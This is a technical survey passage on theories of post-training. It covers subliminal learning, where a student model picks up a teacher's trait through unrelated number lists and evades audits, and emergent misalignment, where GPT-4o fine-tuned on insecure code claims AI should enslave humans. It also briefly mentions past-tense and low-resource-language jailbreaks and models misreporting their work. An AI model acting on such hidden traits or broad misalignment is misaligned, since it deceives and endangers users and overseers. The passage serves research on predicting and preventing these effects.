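Too many SFT examples can increase error if they also vary slightly in directions the base model already handles. Suppose such a direction has variance 1 in the test data and 0.1 in the SFT data. With enough data, SFT changes the weight in that direction from $-1$ to $-5$, and the error of the first guess rises from zero to four times the target. Each SFT prompt constrains $V$ along only one direction, so a small set leaves most of what the base model learned unchanged. In a simulation with 400 dimensions, the error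 first fell as SFT prompts were added, then rose. With strong interference, even a very large set gave higher error than the best small one.

The exact prescription for the best SFT data depends on the odd choice to evaluate the model's first guess, even though SFT taught the model to cover only part of the distance in each step. The danger of overwriting old directions doesn't depend on this choice, since a weight of $-5$ makes later guesses even worse. In small GPT-2-style transformers, too much data harmed SFT but not outcome supervision, as predicted. These experiments used the same regression loss, so they don't test the claim about reinforcement learning.

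### Do the models disagree?

| Model | Training answers | Reward or loss | Features | If the right behaviour is rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu | Base model and random guesses | 1 for a fully correct answer | Frozen | Attempts grow as $1/\alpha$ |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | Current model | 1 if everything written is correct | Fixed bits and products of two bits | Rounds grow as $\log(1/p)$ |
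| Javanmard and colleagues | No sampling | Squared distance from the correct vector | Raw inputs | Gradients become very large |

The first two results are compatible, even though one requirement can be exponential and the other is logarithmic, because the logarithmic one is for the number of training rounds. If one answer in a thousand is a worked solution, a round needs about a thousand samples to find even one, which is the $1/\alpha$ of the barrier. The results are also consistent when the base model never writes a worked solution, since doubling the odds of one leaves them at zero.

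Javanmard and colleagues similarly recommend moderately hard problems, but for nearly the opposite reason. In their model, a very wrong answer produces an enormous gradient because the loss includes the correct answer, which determines the direction of the update. Razin, Zhou and colleagues showed that in reinforcement learning, a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no gradient. Smaller update steps would help with exploding gradients, whereas a model without successes needs more attempts, worked solutions or rewards for individual steps.

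None of the three models describes how practice on easy problems could make hard ones reachable. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It then solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90 per cent, the model will solve the ten-step problem 35 per cent of the time, before it has received any reward on it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base in this way or a similar one, while standard training gets no signal from the problems that most need new reasoning. Shen and colleagues also cite work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning combined pretrained skills into new ones. A theory of this would have to specify which steps different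 problems share. The worst-case bound for the barrier doesn't address this, because it uses problems that share too little.

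## Can a solvable model explain traits that spread beyond the training data?

When two kinds of problem share reasoning steps, training a model on one can improve its performance on the other. Shared weights can also spread traits that nobody meant to train. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's outputs that are unrelated to the trait. A short kernel calculation explains the core of this effect. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. No solvable model yet predicts how far this bad behaviour will spread.

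### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the first effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In the standard experiment, the teacher is a chat model with a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) such as "You love cats." The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard every answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

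Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The original model chose the cat in 3.1 per cent of 2,000 answers. A control student, fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher without the preference, chose it in 2.9 per cent. The student whose teacher had the cat preference chose it in 91.1 per cent.

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from different weights. This suggested that the numbers carry information about the teacher's weights, which only a model with nearly the same weights can use.

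### Why imitation cannot oppose the teacher's change

Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and the teacher then acquires a trait through a small weight change $\Delta$. Take any input $x$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output on $x$ with respect to the weights. To first order, the teacher's output on $x$ now exceeds the student's by $g\cdot\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step to imitate the teacher on $x$, with half the squared difference as the loss, its weights move by

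$$\delta=\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)\,g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)^2\ge0.$$

Because a square can't be negative, the student's step can be perpendicular to the teacher's change but can't point against it. This holds for every input, even those unrelated to the trait.

Suppose the teacher's change is $(1,0)$, the gradient of the output on $x$ is $(0.6,0.8)$ and the learning rate is 1. The teacher's output on $x$ has risen by 0.6, so the student moves by $0.6\times(0.6,0.8)=(0.36,0.48)$. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is 0.36. If the trait is an output with gradient $(1,0)$, the teacher's change raised it by 1 and the student's step raises it by 0.36, even though the student trained only on the output on $x$.

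With a fixed kernel, the result holds for any number of steps. If the student also imitates the teacher on a second input, with gradient $(0.8,-0.6)$, it ends at $(1,0)$ and has copied the teacher exactly. Imitation on inputs that are varied enough therefore transfers the whole weight change, including the trait.

The guarantee is about the weights, and individual outputs can change differently in the student than in the teacher. After the single step in the example, an output with gradient $(0,1)$ rises by 0.48 in the student but didn't change in the teacher. An output with gradient $(0.6,-0.8)$ rises by 0.6 in the teacher but falls by 0.17 in the student. The trait itself can't reverse like this if the teacher learned it in one gradient step, because $\Delta$ then points along the trait's gradient.

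If the student and teacher don't start from the same weights, imitation can move the student against the teacher's change. For example, a student that already outputs 1 more than the teacher on $x$ would move by $-(0.6,0.8)$.

The argument also holds for the loss that language models use. The square becomes the variance of the logit changes that $\Delta$ makes, taken under the model's next-token probabilities. If $\Delta$ adds 1 to the logit of a token that has probability 0.1 and changes no other logit, the agreement is $0.09\,\eta$.

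This result does not carry over to Adam, the optimizer in most of these experiments, because Adam's early steps depend only on the sign of each gradient component. Suppose the teacher's change is $(1,-1.1)$ and the gradient is $(0.8,0.6)$. Ordinary gradient descent moves the student by $0.14\,\eta\,(0.8,0.6)$, which has a small positive inner product with the teacher's change. Adam moves the student by $\eta\,(1,1)$, and the inner product is $-0.1\,\eta$.

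### The kernel account in a small network

Cloud and colleagues also built a small experiment that fits the theory more closely. A network has ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits and a few extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher trains on the digits, using only the class outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial random weights and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to recognize digits without seeing any digits or labels in training.

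Li and colleagues explain this by tracing the signal through the hidden layers that both sets of outputs share. Let $W_z$ be the output weights for the classes and $W_h$ those for the extra outputs. Let $K_\phi(x,u)$ be the kernel of the shared hidden features between a digit $x$ and a noise image $u$. If the teacher takes one step on $x$ and the student one step on $u$, the student's class outputs on $x$ change by

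$$\Delta z(x)\approx-\eta\,\eta_T\,MM^\top\nabla\ell,\qquad M=W_z\,K_\phi(x,u)\,W_h^\top.$$

Here $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the digit loss with respect to the class outputs, and $\eta_T$ is the teacher's learning rate. Training the teacher on the digit changes its extra outputs through $M^\top$, and imitation then changes the student's class outputs through $M$. In the worked case, $M$ is the number 0.6, so $MM^\top$ is 0.36, which is how much the student's trait rose. A matrix of the form $MM^\top$ never turns a vector by more than 90 degrees, so to first order the student's loss on the digit can't rise.

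The experimental results are consistent with this explanation. A student that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2 per cent accuracy, while one with different starting weights reached 9.5 per cent, about what guessing would give. Accuracy was 8.4 per cent when Li and colleagues froze the hidden layers and trained only the weights of the extra outputs, and 73.1 per cent when they froze all the output weights and trained only the hidden layers.

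They also predict that having few extra outputs will limit transfer, because it limits the rank of $M$. Accuracy did rise steeply as they added outputs, and it levelled off somewhere between five and ten. But this limit on rank applies to each noise image separately. Different images transmit different combinations of features, so even a single extra output could transmit a great deal over many images. Having few extra outputs may therefore slow the student's learning more than it restricts what the student can learn.

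To cover real training, which takes many steps, Li and colleagues split the student's update into three parts: the $MM^\top$ term, a term for the drift of the features, and a term for the teacher's other training examples. They argue that the first term accumulates while the other two average out like noise. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured subliminal learning over full training runs. In 100 runs of the digit experiment with three extra outputs, the student's accuracy averaged 55 per cent and ranged from 26 to 76. The gradients for imitation and for recognizing digits had an average cosine of only 0.0075, which was positive on 78 per cent of steps. For scale, two random directions among the network's roughly 270,000 weights would typically have a cosine of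 about 0.002, positive or negative.

This slight agreement was enough to cause the transfer. When Kitkana and Arora removed the agreeing part of the gradient at every step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before. A milder remedy, which temporarily penalizes the student for moving away from its starting outputs, left accuracy at 49 per cent. Removing the agreeing part requires knowing the trait's gradient, so it can't protect against a trait that nobody suspects.

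In this setting, the theory can usefully predict the amount of transfer. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, computes the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's weight change before training the student. The cosine is 0.6 in the worked case. In the digit network, it had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the amount of transfer.

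### Where the argument weakens in language models

Li and colleagues apply their theory to language models by analogy. They measured how often students named the cat, but not the kernel that is supposed to cause it. Some of their results fit the theory. The student chose the cat 90.8 per cent of the time when its teacher had answered prompts made of random numbers, 63.1 per cent with random gibberish, and 34.3 per cent with medical questions. They suggest this is because random inputs overlap with more of the model's features, but medical answers differ from number lists in many other ways.

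Another difficulty is that the theorem requires a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the usual teacher has its original weights and a system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) find that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations. Adding a fixed vector at a layer is the same as changing that layer's bias weights, so the kernel argument should apply approximately to prompted teachers.

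When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the transfer nearly disappeared. Undoing the student's change along the vector it had learned removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the vector's direct effect on the model's preferences had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the preference transferred.

The training method matters more than a simple kernel theory would suggest. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaks at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappears when all the weights are trained. For a preference for wolves in Qwen, the rate rose from a starting value of 8.9 per cent to 20.8 per cent at rank 8 and 50.4 per cent at rank 32, then fell to 10.3 per cent at rank 512. A higher rank should approximate the full kernel better, so the fixed-kernel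 theory does not explain the fall.

Transfer also depended on the prompt. Removing the default system prompt used in training cut the same rank-32 student's wolf rate from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. A kernel can allow for this because the gradient for a question depends on all the text before it.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did obtain transfer in a 160-million-parameter model by training all its weights with plain gradient descent, though the learning rate had to be much higher than with Adam. This contradicts the conclusion of Blank and colleagues that adaptive optimizers such as Adam were necessary, and it suggests that some of the failures were due to training settings.

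Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student need to start from the same weights. They used small Pythia models that differ in the random weights before pretraining, in the order of the pretraining data, or in both. Only the first row of the table meets the theorem's condition, because changing the data order alone leads to different pretrained weights. The middle column gives the share of student runs in which the preference was stronger than in every control run.

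| Shared by teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer without a common start is usually weak, but the largest gain in the last row was 61 points. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows that a common start is sufficient to rule out opposition, not that it is necessary. But the theorem can't be the whole explanation of subliminal learning in language models.

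Part of the remaining signal comes from how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues sampled numbers independently, with each number's probability set by how often it came first in the teacher's answers, and placed them in otherwise neutral lists. These lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in three Pythia models but only 5 to 36 per cent in four OLMo models.

Madl identifies another route, through the output layer, where related words have similar output vectors in independently trained models. After he removed a company's name from the imitation loss, the student's probability for the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value. Making the name's output vector perpendicular to those of its neighbours prevented this increase. The forecast that worked in the digit network is not reliable for such traits. Sycophancy, agreeing with users whether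 or not they are right, spread mainly through the hidden layers. The student acquired about 63 per cent of the teacher's tendency, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it.

### Does the signal have meaning?

A theory of weights does not explain why a love of owls should favour some numbers over others. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the link is mostly an accident of the weights. They contrast this with a link based on meaning, as when a cat-loving teacher writes more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. To test their claim, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a link that depends on meaning, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B.

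This result is compatible with the kernel account, whose one-step guarantee holds for any shared weights, noisy or not. Accidental connections could be why the kernel is nonzero between a list of numbers and a question about animals. Nobody has measured whether the noise increased that kernel. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they tested two models, about eight animals and one way of adding noise, and that the test doesn't prove that noise drives the effect in ordinary models.

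Hadley and Gultepe's other experiments conflict with the steering-vector account. When they applied the preference as a steering vector, the student learned that vector. When they used a system prompt instead, the student learned the preference without any comparable vector, and training a single vector on the same data failed to transfer it. Different models may explain part of the conflict, since Blank and colleagues mainly tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma 3 4B. But the steering vector's direct effect also predicted how well a preference transferred when they tested Llama 3.1 8B, one of Hadley and Gultepe's two models. It is therefore unclear when a theorist can treat a system prompt as a change of bias weights.

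Hadley and Gultepe compare the teacher to a random network, in which similar preferences need not produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer between traits is more systematic than this comparison would suggest. They trained students on data from teachers with 30 different preferences in each category and measured how the student's probability changed for all 30. In all 30 experimental conditions, transfer was stronger between related traits, such as similar colours. The changes that two preferences caused in the teacher's number probabilities also partly predicted transfer between them, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.72.

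In 75.3 per cent of cases, some other trait gained more in the student than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability for green more than for emerald. The same can happen in the worked case, where an output that the teacher never changed rose by 0.48 while the trait rose by 0.36. One could in principle use a kernel theory to calculate which related traits will gain, but this would require the gradients for all of them.

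### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment can occur without a teacher that has a hidden trait. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws but did not mention them. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. In reply to harmless questions, it also asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and praised Nazi ideology.

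On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate rose to about 50 per cent for the more capable GPT-4.1. It also depends heavily on the choice of questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 6 per cent for the original experiment on a broader set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed beforehand.

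The effect did not appear in control models trained on secure code, models trained to comply with harmful requests, or models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for a class. Since the code in the last control was identical, Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind an answer determines how the model generalizes.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Betley and colleagues cite work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips and found misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent. Betley's team also fine-tuned models on number lists from a model instructed to be evil. The lists often included numbers such as 666 and 911. Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data. This experiment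 closely resembles subliminal learning, so both effects may be present in it.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90 per cent of performance on the narrow task. Betley and colleagues had judged early stopping unlikely to help, because misalignment and performance on the coding task kept rising together in their Qwen model.

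### A general solution that is easier to reach

A model may become generally harmful because this fits the training data more easily than becoming harmful in only one field. A linear model with two features shows how this could work. Suppose a general feature for harmful answers has strength 2 on every prompt, and a feature for code has strength 1 on coding prompts and 0 on others. The gradient is then $(2,1)$ for coding prompts and $(2,0)$ for the rest.

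Training raises the tendency to harm by 1 on coding prompts. Gradient descent from zero ends at the weights $(0.4,0.2)$, which raises the tendency on all other prompts by 0.8. The narrow solution, $(0,1)$, fits the training data equally well but requires a weight change more than twice as long. To reach it, a developer would have to add other prompts to the training set with a target of no change.

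If the general feature has strength $s$ and the narrow one has strength $n$, the share of the change that spreads is $s^2/(s^2+n^2)$. Swapping the two strengths in the example reduces this share from 0.8 to 0.2. Whether the model reproduces emergent misalignment therefore depends on these strengths, which come from pretraining, and nobody knows how to obtain them for a real network.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues found in 2026 that language models reach the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, judged by its efficiency and stability. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and tested it on 320 questions. Runs that fitted the narrow data better were generally more misaligned elsewhere. When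 a run was safer than another that had fitted the data less well, the difference was at most about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

These results show that the general solution is easier but don't explain why. In diagonal linear networks, fine-tuning favours features that pretraining has already made strong, because changing their coefficients incurs a smaller penalty. A general tendency to harm might be such a feature in language models, since pretraining text describes many people with bad intentions. The analogy is suggestive, but we don't have a list of a language model's features as we do for a diagonal network.

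### Shared directions inside the model

Interpretability researchers have looked for the general feature directly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of activation directions that exist before fine-tuning and that four unrelated training domains share. Keeping the activations out of these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding the directions to a model that had not undergone the fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4 per cent.

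Applying the same restriction to the weight gradients left the rate at 26.6 per cent. A theory therefore can't rest on the assumption that blocking a harmful direction in the weight updates will block the behaviour.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that different fine-tuning runs converge on similar directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds that independent runs also share some components. Three of the five most important attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, recurred in every run.

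Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model forget its earlier safety training. This may contribute, because Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even after fine-tuning on the most popular human answers to chemistry questions, though the most unpopular answers caused more. But it can't be the full explanation, because Betley and colleagues also saw broad misalignment after fine-tuning a base model, which had no safety training to forget. The base model's misalignment rate was higher than the corresponding chat model's.

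Zhang and colleagues came closest to a forecast. They used the activations on each test question before fine-tuning to predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmless the answers would be afterwards. Questions whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also tended to shift in more similar ways. But they fitted these predictions to scores from models that had already undergone the fine-tuning. The method can indicate which questions are most at risk, but a developer would want to know before training whether a dataset is dangerous at all.

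*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about why such broad generalization occurs. The existing accounts make competing predictions, but each uses a different combination of code, data and models, so they can't be tested against one another.

### Why the kernel settles one sign and not the other

In subliminal learning, when the teacher and student start from the same weights, the same gradient determines both how much of the teacher's change shows in the output and how the student's weights respond. The gradient is therefore multiplied by itself, and the resulting square can't be negative, whatever the network's features are.

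Emergent misalignment depends on the kernel between a training example and a different question, which is the inner product of their gradients and can have either sign. If training raises an output with gradient $(0.6,0.8)$ by 1, an output with gradient $(1,0)$ rises by 0.6 and one with gradient $(-1,0)$ falls by 0.6. Whether training on insecure code makes a harmful answer about medicine more or less likely depends on the pretrained weights, so a theorist has to measure the kernel or derive it from pretraining.

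Even in subliminal learning, the square gives only the direction of the change. The size depends on the inputs and the network, and in language models transfer has ranged from none to almost complete. Size is also the harder part of emergent misalignment to explain, and it matters because a rise of 0.01 in a harmful tendency has very different consequences from a rise of 0.8, though both have the same sign.

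Measuring the kernel once, before fine-tuning, might not be enough either. Betley and colleagues measured the probabilities of misaligned answers in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every ten steps. For about the first 40 steps, these probabilities changed rapidly and similarly whether the model trained on secure or insecure code. They diverged only after that, as misaligned answers became steadily more likely under insecure code. A first-order forecast from the starting weights could therefore have missed the difference between the two datasets.

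By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the first gradient step is already related to broad misalignment, and that the strength of this relation varies with the intent behind the data. The signal may be present in the internal activations from the start and reach the answers only later. If so, a kernel between the training examples and the persona directions would be a better predictor than one between the training examples and the final answers.

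## What would a theory of post-training have to capture to be useful for alignment?

A developer about to fine-tune a model on a new dataset wants to know whether the model will become less honest or less safe. Reading the data isn't enough, because in emergent misalignment the harm appears on questions unrelated to the dataset. A theory that could predict such changes would have to meet seven requirements. Each requirement needs a test that the theory could fail, because a theory that fits every outcome can't predict which one will occur.

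### Behaviour that the training data leaves open

A useful theory has to predict behaviour out of distribution. So far, the most successful forecasts have come from scaling laws, which predict pretraining loss. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers use these forecasts to plan runs and to notice early when one is going wrong. But loss reveals little about how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. The paper cites work showing that people can get around a chatbot's safety training by asking in the past tense, or in a language with little training data. In a fair test, the theorist would receive the base model and the safety data and forecast the refusal rate on such requests before anyone measured it. The theory fails if its forecast is no better than assuming the same refusal rate as on ordinary requests.

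A useful theory also has to predict which of several equally rewarded solutions the network will learn. Suppose a network is trained to steer a mouse through a grid to a piece of cheese, and the cheese is always in the top left corner during training, so going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) cites earlier experiments in which the network still went to the corner when the cheese was moved. The aligned and misaligned motives in Geodesic's toy model pose the same problem. To test a theory, researchers could set up many such pairs of solutions and ask the theorist to predict, before training, which one the network will learn in each pair. Someone guessing would get ten out of ten right about once in a thousand tries.

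### The model's own answers, and the order of the stages

A theory of reinforcement learning must handle data that the model generates itself. One approach reuses old answers and corrects for the change in policy, so an answer that the new policy gives twice as often counts double. Elliott and colleagues use this correction, which gives the right reward on average.

The correction becomes unreliable for rare behaviours. Suppose the old policy shows a behaviour once in a thousand answers and the new one shows it half the time. Each example among the old answers counts 500 times, but more than a third of samples of 1,000 old answers contain no examples. The correction also takes the policies that produced the data as given. A harder test would be to forecast an entire run from the starting policy and the reward, without measurements along the way.

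A theory also has to follow several training stages in order, because a later stage can undo an earlier one. Suppose a one-layer linear model starts with zero weights. One stage trains it to output 1 on the input $(1,0)$, and another trains it to output 0 on $(1,1)$. In that order, the weights go to $(1,0)$ and then to $(0.5,-0.5)$, so the final model outputs only 0.5 on $(1,0)$. In the reverse order, the weights end at $(1,0)$, so the model correctly outputs 1 on $(1,0)$ but also outputs 1 on $(1,1)$, where it should output 0.

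In real models, the effects of earlier training can persist or weaken during later training. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that biases from pretraining survive fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the effects of safety training. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a forum post, describes a paper in which pretraining on text about well-behaved AI greatly reduced misaligned behaviour, and the effect persisted through post-training. A theory of training stages should predict how much of the effect of safety training will survive a given later stage, and what would change if developers swapped the order of the two stages.

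### Features with meaning, measured in advance

A theory also has to describe features that matter for alignment, such as honesty, not just the mathematically simple ones in solvable models. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that functions with human meaning are hard to describe mathematically. They invite the reader to write a formula that tells dogs from cats using pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because this is difficult.

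Finding such features inside a network is also error-prone. Biderman and colleagues describe neurons in BERT, an older language model, that seemed to encode simple concepts only because researchers had looked at a narrow range of text. They also cite a study showing that sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into candidate features, could produce different features from different random starts. A theorist who claims to have found an honesty feature using factual questions should therefore be able to predict behavior in a quite different setting, such as how often the model will misreport the results of its own work after fine-tuning.

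*Thousand-dimensional structure*, a post about research plans at the organization Resolution, proposes looking for low-dimensional structure that describes a model's personas. The hope is that this structure emerges in pretraining and persists through post-training. A theory would then have to track far fewer quantities.

The inputs to the theory must be measurable on a real base model before training. If a formula depends on a task overlap that nobody can measure, a theorist can choose its value afterwards to fit the result. Submitting a sealed forecast computed only from the base weights and the two datasets would rule this out. *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (2024) proposes a suitable kind of input, the pretraining free energy, which requires only pretraining data and is used to choose among versions of a base model. This score ranks base models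 by how well they will adapt, but it may not predict any particular behaviour.

### Spread across runs

Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions of the average case, which suits an engineer choosing a learning rate. For alignment, an average can hide the outcome that matters. If the models from 100 training runs give harmful answers 1 per cent of the time on average, every model may do so occasionally, or one may do so every time and the rest never.

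Training runs sometimes differ greatly. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that when an ability is close to emerging, random variation can split runs into clusters that generalize differently. A theory should therefore predict a distribution of outcomes. If it gives a range that should contain 90 per cent of runs, researchers can test it by training 50 models and counting how many fall inside.

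A useful theory would also have to forecast rare behaviour within a single model. If a model does something dangerous once in a million answers, a test with 10,000 answers will miss it 99 per cent of the time, but users who ask ten million questions a day will see it about ten times. Testing a forecast of that rate would take several million answers, or a way to make the behaviour more common by a known factor.

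### The case for local theories

Simon and colleagues expect that a theory of language models built from first principles will take a long time. In the nearer term, they hope for local theories, which each explain one part of deep learning. They list four pieces that are already useful: scaling laws, rules for adjusting settings to a network's size, kernel methods for tracing behaviour to training examples, and new optimizers.

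They also divide the study of deep learning into three levels: learning theory is its physics, mechanistic interpretability (the search for mechanisms inside a trained network) is its biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals is its psychology. They think all three will be necessary. Under this division, a theory of learning wouldn't have to define honesty by itself, but it couldn't forecast whether training will make a model honest until someone connected it to the other levels.

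They make a fairly modest case that such a theory would help with safety. A theory that identified the important variables would make AI easier to regulate, since governments struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They also argue that the theory would be useful even if AI soon does this research itself, because people will still need to oversee AI systems, and a theory they can follow would help.

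The reviewer in the LessWrong post *Quick Paper Review* is not convinced by the paper's argument that some theory will exist, and finds its argument that the theory will be useful or broad even weaker. The reviewer sees only one notable practical result, the rules for scaling hyperparameters, and thinks engineers could have found these by experiment or from toy models. Engineers told the reviewer that academic learning theory had not been useful for language models in practice. The reviewer also sees no hope that such a theory could reveal the algorithms inside a particular network, so it could not be used to audit one.

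The first criticism is somewhat too strong for fine-tuning, where researchers have used kernels to find wrong labels and choose training data. As for the second, a kernel computed from a downloaded model's gradients does describe that particular model, but it can't show how the model arrives at an answer, which an auditor looking for a hidden goal would need to know.

### Is a theory of data what is missing?

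A commenter on the review draws a different lesson from the same lack of results. The commenter thinks deep learning theory has become quite sophisticated, so its failure to explain the best language models suggests that the important complexity is in the data. For example, writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but a theorist who had only the loss functions of the three tasks would have no principled way to tell.

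The reviewer replies that theory was already sophisticated in 2016, when experiments showed that networks could memorize random labels, so researchers knew even then that an explanation of generalization had to refer to what the network was learning. The reviewer adds that the useful insights rarely needed heavy mathematics. For example, toy models of how networks store many features led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading AI company uses in production. And if theories of learning have failed in practice, the reviewer sees no reason to expect more from a theory of data. The learner matters too, since a system that can't learn won't generalize from any dataset.

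The Ruby example concerns task overlap, so it bears directly on fine-tuning. A pretrained network's gradients partly answer the question by showing how strongly training on Ruby would affect its performance on Python. But this measures the similarity that one network has learned and doesn't explain how that similarity arises from the data.

Hoogland (2025), in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, also emphasizes the role of data, because training the same architecture on different data gives completely different models, while different architectures often learn similar representations from the same data. Simon and colleagues want a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it. A theory of post-training seems to need both, since the same fine-tuning set made some open models broadly misaligned and left others nearly unaffected.

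### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose a standard for judging such efforts. They criticise developers for patching unwanted behaviour after pretraining instead of asking why it arose. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the model's bias in place.

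They describe three abilities researchers should have, each harder than the one before. The first is to predict a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins. The second is to intervene when a run is heading toward a bad outcome. The third is to design a training procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance.

Even simple design problems are unsolved. Suppose a developer wants an image generator's pictures of a profession to include the same proportion of women as the profession itself. Training on images with that same proportion isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that works.

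They treat the three abilities as signs of understanding, not as the goal. A curve fitted to past runs can predict without explaining, and a large enough search can find a recipe that works for unknown reasons. The distinction matters most for intervention. If a measurement predicts dishonesty only because the two usually occur together, training the model to improve the measurement may leave the model just as dishonest.

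Many people who work on safety argue that companies are releasing models now, so there is no time to wait for deeper understanding. Biderman and colleagues accept the need for short-term fixes, but they blame overreliance on them for recurring failures, such as prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. They want training science to supplement these fixes. Their argument supports studying how behaviour develops during training, but researchers can also do that by experiment, without a solvable model.

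### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from a different simplification. It replaces gradient descent with an ideal Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. For a region of weights around a solution $w^*$, minus the logarithm of the region's unnormalized probability after $n$ examples is approximately

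$$F = n\,L_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n,$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the data. The learner favours regions with low $F$. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures complexity. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. With two weights and the loss $u^2+v^2$, these weights form a disc and $\lambda=1$. With the loss $(u+v)^2$ they form a strip around a line of equally good solutions, and $\lambda=\tfrac12$.

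If two solutions fit the data equally well, the simpler one, which has the lower $\lambda$, is more probable. After 10,000 examples, a difference of $\tfrac12$ in $\lambda$ makes it about 100 times as probable, all else being equal. A simpler solution can also be more probable than a more accurate one until the learner has seen enough data. If its $\lambda$ is lower by 10 and its loss is higher by 0.01, it stays more probable until about 9,100 examples. The theory therefore predicts which of several equally rewarded solutions will be most probable, at least for this ideal learner.

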